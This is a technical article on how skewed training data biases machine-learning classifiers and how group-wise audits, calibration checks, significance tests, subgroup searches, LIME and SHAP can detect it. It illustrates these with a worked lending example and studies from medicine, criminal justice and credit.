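# Detecting bias from skewed training data with feature attributions and partial dependence plots

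## How skewed data produces biased predictions, and what the two kinds of explanation show

Feature attributions and partial dependence plots are two ways to explain a machine-learning model's predictions. An attribution divides a single prediction among the model's inputs, so a bank can see how much an applicant's income raised or lowered their risk score. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input changes. Developers and auditors use both to look for bias that a model has picked up from its training data, the past cases it learned from. The risk of such bias is greatest when that data is skewed, meaning that its mix of outcomes, groups, feature combinations or labels differs from the cases the model will be used on, or from the truth.

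Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes facts about a case, called features, and returns the probability of some outcome, such as a loan default or a disease. To train one, a developer supplies records that include the right answer, called the label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions closely fit those labels.

### Why common cases outweigh rare ones

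A loss function measures fit as the distance between each prediction and the recorded label, and training searches for the model with the lowest average loss over all the records, each counted equally. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the records come from two groups, the overall average is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the records. If one group supplies 95% of the records and the other 5%, a change that cuts the large group's average loss by one unit lowers the overall average as long as it raises the small group's average loss by less than 19 units.

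This arithmetic does harm only when the model has to compromise between groups. If one rule fits both groups, the model can learn it from the majority's records, which also helps the minority. If the groups follow different rules and the inputs identify each person's group, a flexible model with enough records can learn both rules. But if the rules differ and the inputs don't separate the groups, the model must apply the same weighted mix of the groups' true relationships to everyone, as Jones and Glocker (2025) explain in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this aggregation bias in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Equal group sizes would not fix it, because a single model may still fit neither group well.

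### Four kinds of skew

Unequal weight is only one way that data can bias predictions, and a remedy for one cause can fail on another. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she narrows the gap by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability using ratings by human assessors, and it rarely favours women. Collecting more women's records doesn't help him, because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

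Class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, is the simplest kind of skew. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows that when an outcome occurs in 1% of cases, a model that always predicts the common class is 99% accurate but detects no true case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a milder and more typical example. The researchers trained one disease classifier on a balanced set of dengue, influenza and common-cold cases. For a second classifier, they kept only 5% of the influenza and cold cases, which left 95,979 dengue records and 10,862 others. The second model scored 95.0% on its own training data, where always answering "dengue" would have scored about 90%. On the same test set, it scored 73.2% and the balanced model scored 81.9%.

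Such imbalance is common in medicine. The scoping review *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) defined it as an outcome rarer than 20% and found it in 71.7% of the studies it assessed for imbalance. More than half of the affected studies did nothing to correct it. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared three models that sort cells by type on three datasets. For every model on every dataset, overall accuracy was higher than recall on the rare types (the share of those cells that the model identified). Imbalance can also be concentrated in parts of the data. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) points out that if doctors detect or report a disease less often in some kinds of patient, the common class dominates the data for those patients, even where true cases occur.

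Group under-representation means that a group supplies few of the records, whatever their outcomes. Wang and colleagues studied the automatic scoring of short answers in the California Science Test. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and top-scoring answers from those pupils made up less than 1% of the total. The researchers trained a language model on a small sample to imitate the usual shortage of data. On all five test questions, the gap in the rate of top scores between English learners and other pupils was wider in the model's scores than in those of human raters. The difference was small, about 1.2 percentage points on average, but it held up across repeated training runs. Suresh and Guttag note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a faithful sample will probably yield a less robust model for that group.

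A third kind is the spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting the tube. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested a newer model, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, their drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected by eye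 were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately strengthened the link between drains and collapsed lungs, using training data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and most healthy lungs had none. Their standard classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern, but only 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that broke it, such as a collapsed lung without a drain. The test set held just 100 images, but ten training runs gave nearly the same result. Another of their classifiers was over-confident about patients with a drain and under-confident about the rest, so a spurious signal can also cause opposite errors for two groups of people.

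The fourth kind lies in the labels themselves, when people or systems record outcomes differently for different groups. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined chronic kidney disease in British health records. Patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of receiving the relevant urine test, so doctors missed more of the disease in everyone else. Equal testing would have produced an estimated 1.55 diagnoses among patients without diabetes for every one that a standard model predicted. This estimate depends on assumptions about how the disease progresses. In simulated data, where the truth is known, the standard model had a similar shortfall, with a ratio of 1.34.

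Testing rates also differ between racial groups. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two American hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of the White patients had a blood culture, against 9.5% of the Black patients. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. These gaps are modest, but they matter because developers often label untested patients as healthy. The study did not measure their effect on any model.

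Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing for one group. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a well-known case from Obermeyer and colleagues in which an algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had lower costs because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm understated their needs. An ordinary test on held-out records would have missed this because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, such a test checks whether the model predicts the label, not whether the label measures what matters.

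*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage each kind of skew does. The study altered the training portions of seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the models on untouched records. Its main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of real positives that the model finds. Removing the disadvantaged group from training altogether widened the gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Wrong labels had a much larger effect. In an income dataset, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21, the same rise as deleting every woman from the training data.

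Wrong labels had the largest effect where other features strongly predicted group membership. Such features are called proxies, and strong ones let a model apply the wrong labels to the affected group alone. Jones and Glocker found the same pattern in medical images after relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier had trouble recognising the group from the image, and it fell more as the group became easier to recognise.

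Under-representation can still do considerable harm if the missing group follows a different rule from the majority. It does little harm if the same rule holds for both, which seems a plausible reading of many of Ceccon and colleagues' comparisons.

### A lending example

A hypothetical lender has data on 10,000 past loans, and the only financial information it has about each borrower is whether their income is regular or irregular. Group A has 9,500 borrowers, of whom 20% have irregular income. Their default rate is 30% if their income is irregular and 10% if it is regular. Group B has 500 seasonal workers, for whom irregular income is normal. 80% of them have it, and their default rate is 10% whether their income is regular or irregular.

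The lender trains two models. The pooled model receives only the type of income, and the group-aware model also receives the group.

| Group and income | Loans | Defaults | True rate | Pooled model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, irregular | 1,900 | 570 | 30% | 26.5% | 30% |
| A, regular | 7,600 | 760 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B, irregular | 400 | 40 | 10% | 26.5% | 10% |
| B, regular | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

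The pooled model cannot distinguish the 2,300 borrowers with irregular income from one another, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is their overall default rate, 610 in 2,300, or 26.5%. Group A makes up 83% of those borrowers and group B 17%, so this rate is the average of 30% and 10% with those weights. All the labels are correct, and the sample may match the lender's customers perfectly. The error arises because borrowers with irregular income default at a different rate in the smaller group, and the model has no input that shows which group a borrower belongs to.

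### Error and disparity

An error is systematic if it goes in the same direction, on average, for an identifiable set of cases. The pooled model makes two such errors. It overstates the risk of seasonal workers with irregular income by 16.5 percentage points and understates the risk of group A borrowers with irregular income by 3.5 points. Because group A has many more of these borrowers, the two errors cancel exactly in the total, and the model's average prediction equals the lender's actual default rate of 13.8%.

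A disparity is a difference between groups in predictions or error rates, and it may or may not be a mistake. Among borrowers with irregular income, the group-aware model predicts 30% for group A and 10% for group B. This disparity is large, but both predictions are correct. The pooled model predicts 26.5% for both groups, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. Across all borrowers, its predictions average 13.3% for group A and 23.2% for group B, while the true rates are 14% and 10%, so it produces a disparity in the wrong direction.

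Fairness measures differ in which of these they detect. Demographic parity, one of the measures that Ceccon and colleagues report, compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction, regardless of who deserved it. The gap in true positive rates also depends on the recorded outcomes. Wang and colleagues subtract the gap already present in the human scores from the gap in the model's scores, which leaves the part that training added.

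Accuracy alone does not determine whether a disparity is acceptable. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of the largest American companies. Results that matched that figure would have been accurate, but people could still reasonably object to them.

### What the two explanations describe

A feature attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to the difference between the prediction for one case and a reference, usually the model's average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average patient's predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. Age might add two percentage points and blood pressure four, while current medication subtracts one, for a total difference of five. The two most widely used methods are SHAP, which divides the difference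 among the features using a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the case.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction across all records changes with one feature. The analyst sets that feature to the same value in every record, keeps the other features unchanged, and averages the model's resulting predictions. Repeating this for each value of the feature gives a curve. For the pooled lending model, the curve has only two points, 10% for regular income and 26.5% for irregular income.

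Both methods use a model and a set of feature values but not the true outcomes, so neither can by itself show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose a second lender has the same 10,000 borrowers, except that those with irregular income default at a rate of 26.5% in both groups. Its pooled model, attributions and plots would be identical to the first lender's. The model would predict the correct risk for everyone with irregular income at the second lender, but more than double the true risk for 400 people at the first. Detecting this difference requires repayment records split by group.

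Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that explanations of medical models describe associations the model has learned, and that the model's accuracy on new patients needs a separate test on held-out data. They also cite a risk model, reported by Caruana and colleagues, that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. An attribution for such a patient would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only a reader who knew how hospitals treat asthma would recognise the danger of acting on that prediction.

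## Measuring errors by group before explaining them

Feature attributions and partial dependence plots don't use the true outcomes, so an audit starts by comparing the model's predictions with those outcomes. The auditor does this separately for each group, using records that the model was not trained on. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to, even if the model doesn't receive that information.

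### Error rates and calibration

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, in this case the share of non-defaulters whom the lender refuses. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, in this case the share of defaulters whom the lender approves.

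Calibration concerns the predicted probabilities and needs no cut-off. A model is calibrated if 26.5% of the people with a predicted risk of 26.5% default, and the same holds for every other prediction. It is calibrated by group if this is true within each group. A quick check is to compare each group's average prediction with its actual default rate.

| | Pooled model, group A | Pooled model, group B | Group-aware model, group A | Group-aware model, group B |
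|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 13.3% | 23.2% | 14% | 10% |
| Actual default rate | 14% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 16.3% | 80% | 16.3% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 57.1% | 20% | 57.1% | 100% |

The pooled model looks perfectly calibrated overall. Its average prediction matches the actual default rate of 13.8%, and its two possible predictions, 10% and 26.5%, match the default rates of the people who receive them. The auditor sees the error only after splitting the results by group, which shows that the lender would refuse 360 of the 450 seasonal workers who repaid their loans.

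A gap in error rates is weaker evidence of a mistake than a gap in calibration. The group-aware model predicts the true rate for everyone, but its false positive and false negative rates differ widely between the groups because it correctly places every seasonal worker below the cut-off.

The same tension underlies a long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, reanalysed records of 6,781 people. They found with 90% confidence that, among defendants labelled high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants.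 So the label was, if anything, more reliable for Black defendants, even though Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to receive it than white defendants who did not reoffend.

The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) sets out an audit procedure for medical risk models and works through three cases. For a sepsis alarm, the worst harm is a missed case, so the paper gives priority to the false negative rate, compared at a fixed rate of alarms. It makes the same choice for a model that decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital. The third model predicts death in hospital. Doctors use its predictions as probabilities, for example when they discuss treatment with families, so calibration matters most. By the same reasoning, a lender that refuses applicants should look at false positives, and one that sets interest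 rates by risk should look at calibration.

Averages can also hide errors within a group. In KAISEN's tests on synthetic patients, the calibration error in a group's worst band of predictions was about five times the group's average calibration error.

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model on records of 366,825 episodes of opioid addiction treatment to predict which patients would drop out early. Among patients who did not drop out, the models wrongly flagged Black patients more often than white patients, by 25 to 30 percentage points. Among patients who did drop out, the models correctly flagged Black patients more often, by 22 to 25 points. The recorded dropout rate was about 60% for Black patients and 53% for white patients, so some gap in flags would have appeared even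 with accurate probabilities. Checking calibration by race would show how much of the gap reflects error.

### How small a group can be

Suppose the lender tests the pooled model on 2,000 new loans with the usual mix of borrowers. About 80 go to seasonal workers with irregular income. At a predicted risk of 26.5% each, about 21 of these workers should default, but only 8 do. If the predictions were right, the number of defaults would vary between samples with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.265 × 0.735), or about 3.9. Eight is more than three standard deviations below the expected number, and a count this low would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 samples.

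A sample of 500 new loans would include about 20 such borrowers. The predictions imply 5.3 defaults, and 2 occur. The default rate is again 10%, but if the predictions were accurate, two or fewer defaults would still occur in about 7% of samples, so the lender can't rule out chance.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. At the usual 5% significance level, a test would detect the pooled model's error in about 97% of samples with 80 of these borrowers, but in only 39% of samples with 20. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap that a test would detect with a given power, usually 80%. It is about 13 percentage points with 80 borrowers and 22 points with 20, and the actual error of 16.5 points is between the two.

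Many audits apply one fixed limit to every group, regardless of its size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how far a group's results must differ from the overall rate to count as evidence of disadvantage. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If it refuses 90% overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. The same problem also affects error rates, often more severely. The false negative rate is calculated only from people who actually had the outcome, so a group of several hundred may supply only a few cases.

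Roy and colleagues tested how much statistical significance depends on this limit. They generated synthetic patients for 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and housing. They defined the gap in each comparison as the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. They estimated the minimum detectable gap as 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of positive cases in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed reference rate. The raw size of a gap correlated only moderately with the number of diseases in which it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78.

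The average gap by race was 0.27 and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 0.19, but significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The gap by age was 0.11 and never significant. However, the test could not reliably have detected an age gap below 0.33, so this result does not show that the model treated age groups alike.

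The ratio is more useful for ranking than as a cut-off. The gap by neighbourhood deprivation was below its estimated minimum (0.54 against 0.67) but still significant for every disease. All these numbers come from data the researchers generated themselves, so they show how the audit behaves, not how large such gaps are among real patients.

When few records have known outcomes, an audit can also use records without them. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, used a small labelled set to estimate the missing outcomes in a large unlabelled one. In two medical audits, this cut the variance of their fairness estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of labelled records would. If a group is still too small to assess, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting it as unresolved, along with its size, confidence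 interval and minimum detectable effect. If an auditor suspects harm in such a group, the paper recommends examining the decision process, including the features it uses.

### When the test data hide the error

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same skew. If a group makes up 5% of the training records, it will make up about 5% of the test records, and the model's errors on that group will barely affect the overall score. Reporting results by group solves this problem if the test set contains enough of the group's members.

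Selection is harder to deal with, because a lender learns only whether the people it accepts repay. Suppose the lender starts using the pooled model and refuses everyone with irregular income. Its next test set will contain only borrowers with regular income, whose risk is 10% in both groups, as the model predicts. An audit by group would then show no error, even though the lender was still refusing seasonal workers because the model predicted more than twice their true risk.

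Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that tests on accepted applicants generally make a credit model look better than it is. As an alternative, they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which represented everyone who applied. Such a sample costs money because some of the loans go to people the lender would normally refuse for good reason. They also propose a cheaper method that combines data on accepted and rejected applicants, using prior knowledge about how often the rejected ones would have defaulted.

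Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes does not reveal bias in the labels themselves. Suppose seasonal workers often pay late but in full, and the lender's system records many of these late payments as defaults. The records might then show 120 defaults among the 400 seasonal workers with irregular income, when only 40 failed to repay. The recorded rate would be 30%, the same as in group A. A pooled model trained on these records would predict 30% for everyone with irregular income, and an audit would find it perfectly calibrated in both groups. Unlike Ceccon and colleagues, who had correct labels for testing, an auditor usually has only the recorded ones.

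One way to look for biased labels without knowing the true ones is to train a second model and check whether its disagreements with the labels are concentrated in one group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this approach on images and found that it became less sensitive when the second model learned the labels' systematic errors. The paper treats the results as signs of possible bias and notes that a small set of carefully checked labels can confirm them. The lender could do this by checking a sample of recorded defaults to see who eventually repaid.

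### Searching for groups nobody listed

Auditors usually compare groups they chose in advance, such as men and women, but a model may fail for a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to check. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing to search for such groups. The algorithm sorts the test records by a characteristic such as age and calculates each record's residual, the prediction minus the outcome. It subtracts the average residual from each one and keeps a running total as it moves through the sorted list. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model overestimates for young people and underestimates for old people, the total rises and then falls.

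The algorithm divides the total's largest distance from zero by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of records. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level when testing a single characteristic. The algorithm then splits the records where the total was furthest from zero and searches each part again. It also runs a similar test on the squared residuals to separate groups whose predictions are too high or too low on average from groups whose predictions are merely erratic.

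In the lending example, the average residual is −0.7 points in group A and +13.2 points in group B, so with enough records the search would separate the groups. It would then find that all of group B's errors are among people with irregular income. But this works only if the test data record who is a seasonal worker. If they record only the type of income, the two groups' errors cancel exactly, and no search can find them.

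Debelak tested the method on simulated essay scores for 500 pupils, with a bias against a minority. It detected the bias in 91% of trials with 100 minority pupils, but in only 32% of trials with 50. In another simulation, the bias depended on the essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The method always detected a problem, but it identified the topic correctly in only 66% of trials. A subgroup found by searching may therefore only overlap with the group that the model treats differently.

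Searching through groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if the model treats them all alike. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, each p-value must be below 0.25% to count as significant. The result for the 80 seasonal workers would still be significant if the auditor had tested 50 groups.

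Bonferroni can miss real problems when there are many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. For 20 groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group ranked before it. Cherian and Candès use this procedure to flag groups, since a false alarm does less harm than wrongly declaring a model fair. In the COMPAS data, the procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least five points above average.

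The auditor must also test a suspected group on records that were not used to find it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, show in simulations that a search will find apparent differences between groups even where none exist. The differences disappeared when they checked the same groups on fresh records.

They audited a score that the Dutch student finance agency used to choose which students to investigate for grant fraud. They had no data on individual students' ethnic background, so they grouped students by education, age and distance from their parents' home. In one group, the score marked 50% of students as high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Based on national statistics, an estimated 41% of the students in that group had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

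The score used the same three characteristics as the search, so large differences in risk labels between the groups were almost inevitable. The important finding was the link with migration background. The audit found a disparity but could not show whether the labels were wrong, because only 3,179 students had gone through a manual review that established the truth.

### From an error to its cause

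Establishing an error does not identify its cause. An auditor can look for the cause by dividing the gap between groups among the model's features, or by retraining the model on different data. KAISEN includes a simpler diagnostic, meant to distinguish gaps caused by the model's use of proxy features from gaps caused by wrong labels. The first part replaces the disadvantaged group's proxy values with those typical of another group and measures how far the predictions move. The second measures whether predictions differ more from recorded outcomes in that group than elsewhere. Roy and colleagues compared both results with those from matched synthetic data without the added bias.

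The diagnostic was right in all 144 controlled cases, where the data contained one of these problems or neither and the researchers had specified the proxy columns correctly. When both problems were present, it could still identify only one, which was the model in 21 of 48 cases and the labels in 27. When the researchers gave it the wrong proxy columns, it never identified the model as the source of the problem in 48 cases. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12, with no warning that anything was wrong. Roy and colleagues therefore advise auditors to choose and justify the proxy columns before the audit and to publish the list with the result.

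## Computing attributions for single predictions

An audit by group shows which groups receive wrong predictions, and attributions can help show which features produced them. For example, the pooled model predicts a 26.5% risk of default for a seasonal worker with irregular income, while the group-aware model predicts the correct 10%. LIME and SHAP both explain such predictions by changing some of the applicant's features and recording how the prediction changes. The analyst has to make several choices when using either method, and with skewed data those choices can change the size of an attribution or remove it.

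### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method has five steps, which together produce a simple model that holds near a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its features at random.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the weighted predictions.
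5. Read the coefficients of the linear model as the attributions.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here f is the model under study and z is an altered copy of the original input. The input to g is z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which features of the copy still match the original. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. Distant copies get almost no weight when σ is small, and their weight rises towards 1 as σ grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity in g. Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to a fixed number of features, which they select with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the selected features by least squares.

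One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME gave large coefficients to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts had the same spurious signal, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

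Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard LIME software for tabular data. By default, it divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of records. The user chooses the reference dataset that determines the bins (*Explaining the Explainer*, 2020). The software then makes 5,000 altered copies of the record being explained. It picks the bin for each feature independently, so the copies lose any correlation between features. A copy's weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features on which it differs from the original and ν is the kernel width. The default width is √(0.75d) for d features.

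Kernel width matters a great deal for the seasonal worker. Suppose LIME explains the group-aware model, and the copies take each feature's value at its frequency in the lender's data. Then 23% of the copies have irregular income and only 5% belong to group B. The model predicts 30% for copies in group A with irregular income and 10% for all others. With unlimited copies and no penalty on the coefficients, the results are:

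| Kernel width | Weight of a copy with one feature changed | Irregular income | Group B | Linear model's prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | +19.0 points | −4.6 points | 24.6% |
| 1.22 (default) | 0.72 | +18.6 points | −5.9 points | 23.1% |
| 0.33 | 0.01 | +3.2 points | −19.4 points | 10.1% |

Irregular income does not affect the group-aware model's predictions in group B, so a faithful local coefficient would be close to zero. The default setting gives +18.6 points, nearly the full 20-point effect in group A, because 95% of the copies belong to group A. An analyst can detect this problem by comparing the last column with the model's actual prediction of 10%.

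A narrow kernel gives a better answer here, but its coefficients vary from run to run because they depend on so little data. Of 5,000 copies, about 190 would differ from the applicant only in income, and at a weight of 0.01 each, they would count as about two. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that one coefficient for a wine-quality model changed sign as the kernel width varied. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. Wide kernels produce stable coefficients, but when a group is rare, those coefficients may describe the majority instead.

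### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the reference.

The calculation starts with a value function, v(S), which is the model's average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. In the most common version, the analyst keeps the known features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from each record of the background data in turn, and averages the predictions. With all 10,000 loans as the background, the group-aware model gives these values for the seasonal worker:

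| Known features | Calculation | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average prediction over all records | 13.8% |
| Irregular income | 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 10% | 29% |
| Group B | 10% for either type of income | 10% |
| Both | The prediction itself | 10% |

A feature's contribution depends on what is already known. If income comes first, it raises the prediction from 13.8% to 29%, a contribution of +15.2 points, and the group then lowers it by 19 points. If the group comes first, it lowers the prediction by 3.8 points, and income then adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

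- Irregular income: (15.2 + 0) / 2 = +7.6 points
- Group B: (−19 − 3.8) / 2 = −11.4 points

The two attributions add up to −3.8 points, exactly the difference between the prediction of 10% and the average of 13.8%.

For a model with M features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S.

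Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only additive method with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the reference add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, its attribution doesn't fall. These properties determine how SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the reference for a given v, but not which v to use.

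Irregular income makes no difference to anyone in group B, so it would be wrong to read the +7.6 points as the model penalising this applicant for irregular income. The number comes entirely from the order in which income is considered before the group is known, when the applicant has a 95% chance of belonging to group A. It therefore combines an effect in group A with the absence of one in group B. An extension of SHAP can report such combined effects separately.

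### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with 20, so analysts usually need a faster method. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for any kind of model, fits a weighted linear regression to the values of v(S), much as LIME does. It gives each set of s features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the reference and the prediction exactly. Very small and very large sets count most. With 15 features, a set of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a set of seven.

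In the lending example, the regression fits the two middle values, 29% and 10%, with equal weight, and the attributions must add up to −3.8 points. The solution is again +7.6 and −11.4. LIME's weights are rules of thumb that generally don't produce Shapley values, so its linear model could predict 23.1% for an applicant whose actual prediction was 10%.

With many features, KernelSHAP has to work from a sample of the sets, which adds random noise. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that low-noise explanations for their kidney disease data, with 333 features, would take almost two days of processor time. Their alternative, TreeSHAP, works only for models built from decision trees, but it computes the Shapley values exactly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes the main idea, which is to go through each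 tree once and track the proportion of all feature sets that would reach each leaf. The running time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves and a depth of four, this product is 256,000, however many features there are.

TreeSHAP removes the sampling noise, though attributions can still differ between retrained versions of a model. It also offers two value functions. By default, it handles an unknown feature by following both branches of the tree and weighting them by the number of training records that went down each, so the training data, including any skew, becomes the reference. The other option treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones from background data that the analyst supplies. Two analysts can therefore compute exact SHAP values for the same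 prediction and get different results.

### Choosing the background data

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that studies should report them alongside the results. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Among SHAP's assumptions, skewed data most directly affects the background dataset.

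The group-aware model's prediction for the seasonal worker is 10% whichever background the lender uses, but the attributions change:

| Background | Average prediction | Irregular income | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 records | 13.8% | +7.6 points | −11.4 points |
| Group A only | 14% | +8 points | −12 points |
| Equal numbers from each group | 12% | +4 points | −6 points |
| Group B only | 10% | 0 | 0 |

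Both attributions are proportional to group A's share of the background. With all the records as background, SHAP compares this applicant's prediction with the average borrower's. With only group B, it compares the prediction with the average seasonal worker's, which is the same, so both attributions are zero. Both sets of attributions are correct, but only the second shows that the model ignores income within group B.

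Comparing people only with their own group can hide much of an error that affects most of the group. In the pooled model, with all the records as background, irregular income adds 12.7 points to the seasonal worker's prediction, taking it from 13.8% to 26.5%. With only group B as background, it adds 3.3 points, because 80% of seasonal workers have irregular income and the same inflated prediction. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by computing the attributions with each background and reporting the average prediction for each.

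A small background sample can miss a group entirely, even if it is drawn at random. A random sample of 20 loans has a 36% chance of including none made to seasonal workers. If it includes none, the group attribution for every group A applicant is exactly zero, even though the model uses the group. The analyst can prevent this by sampling each group separately and weighting the records to match the intended population.

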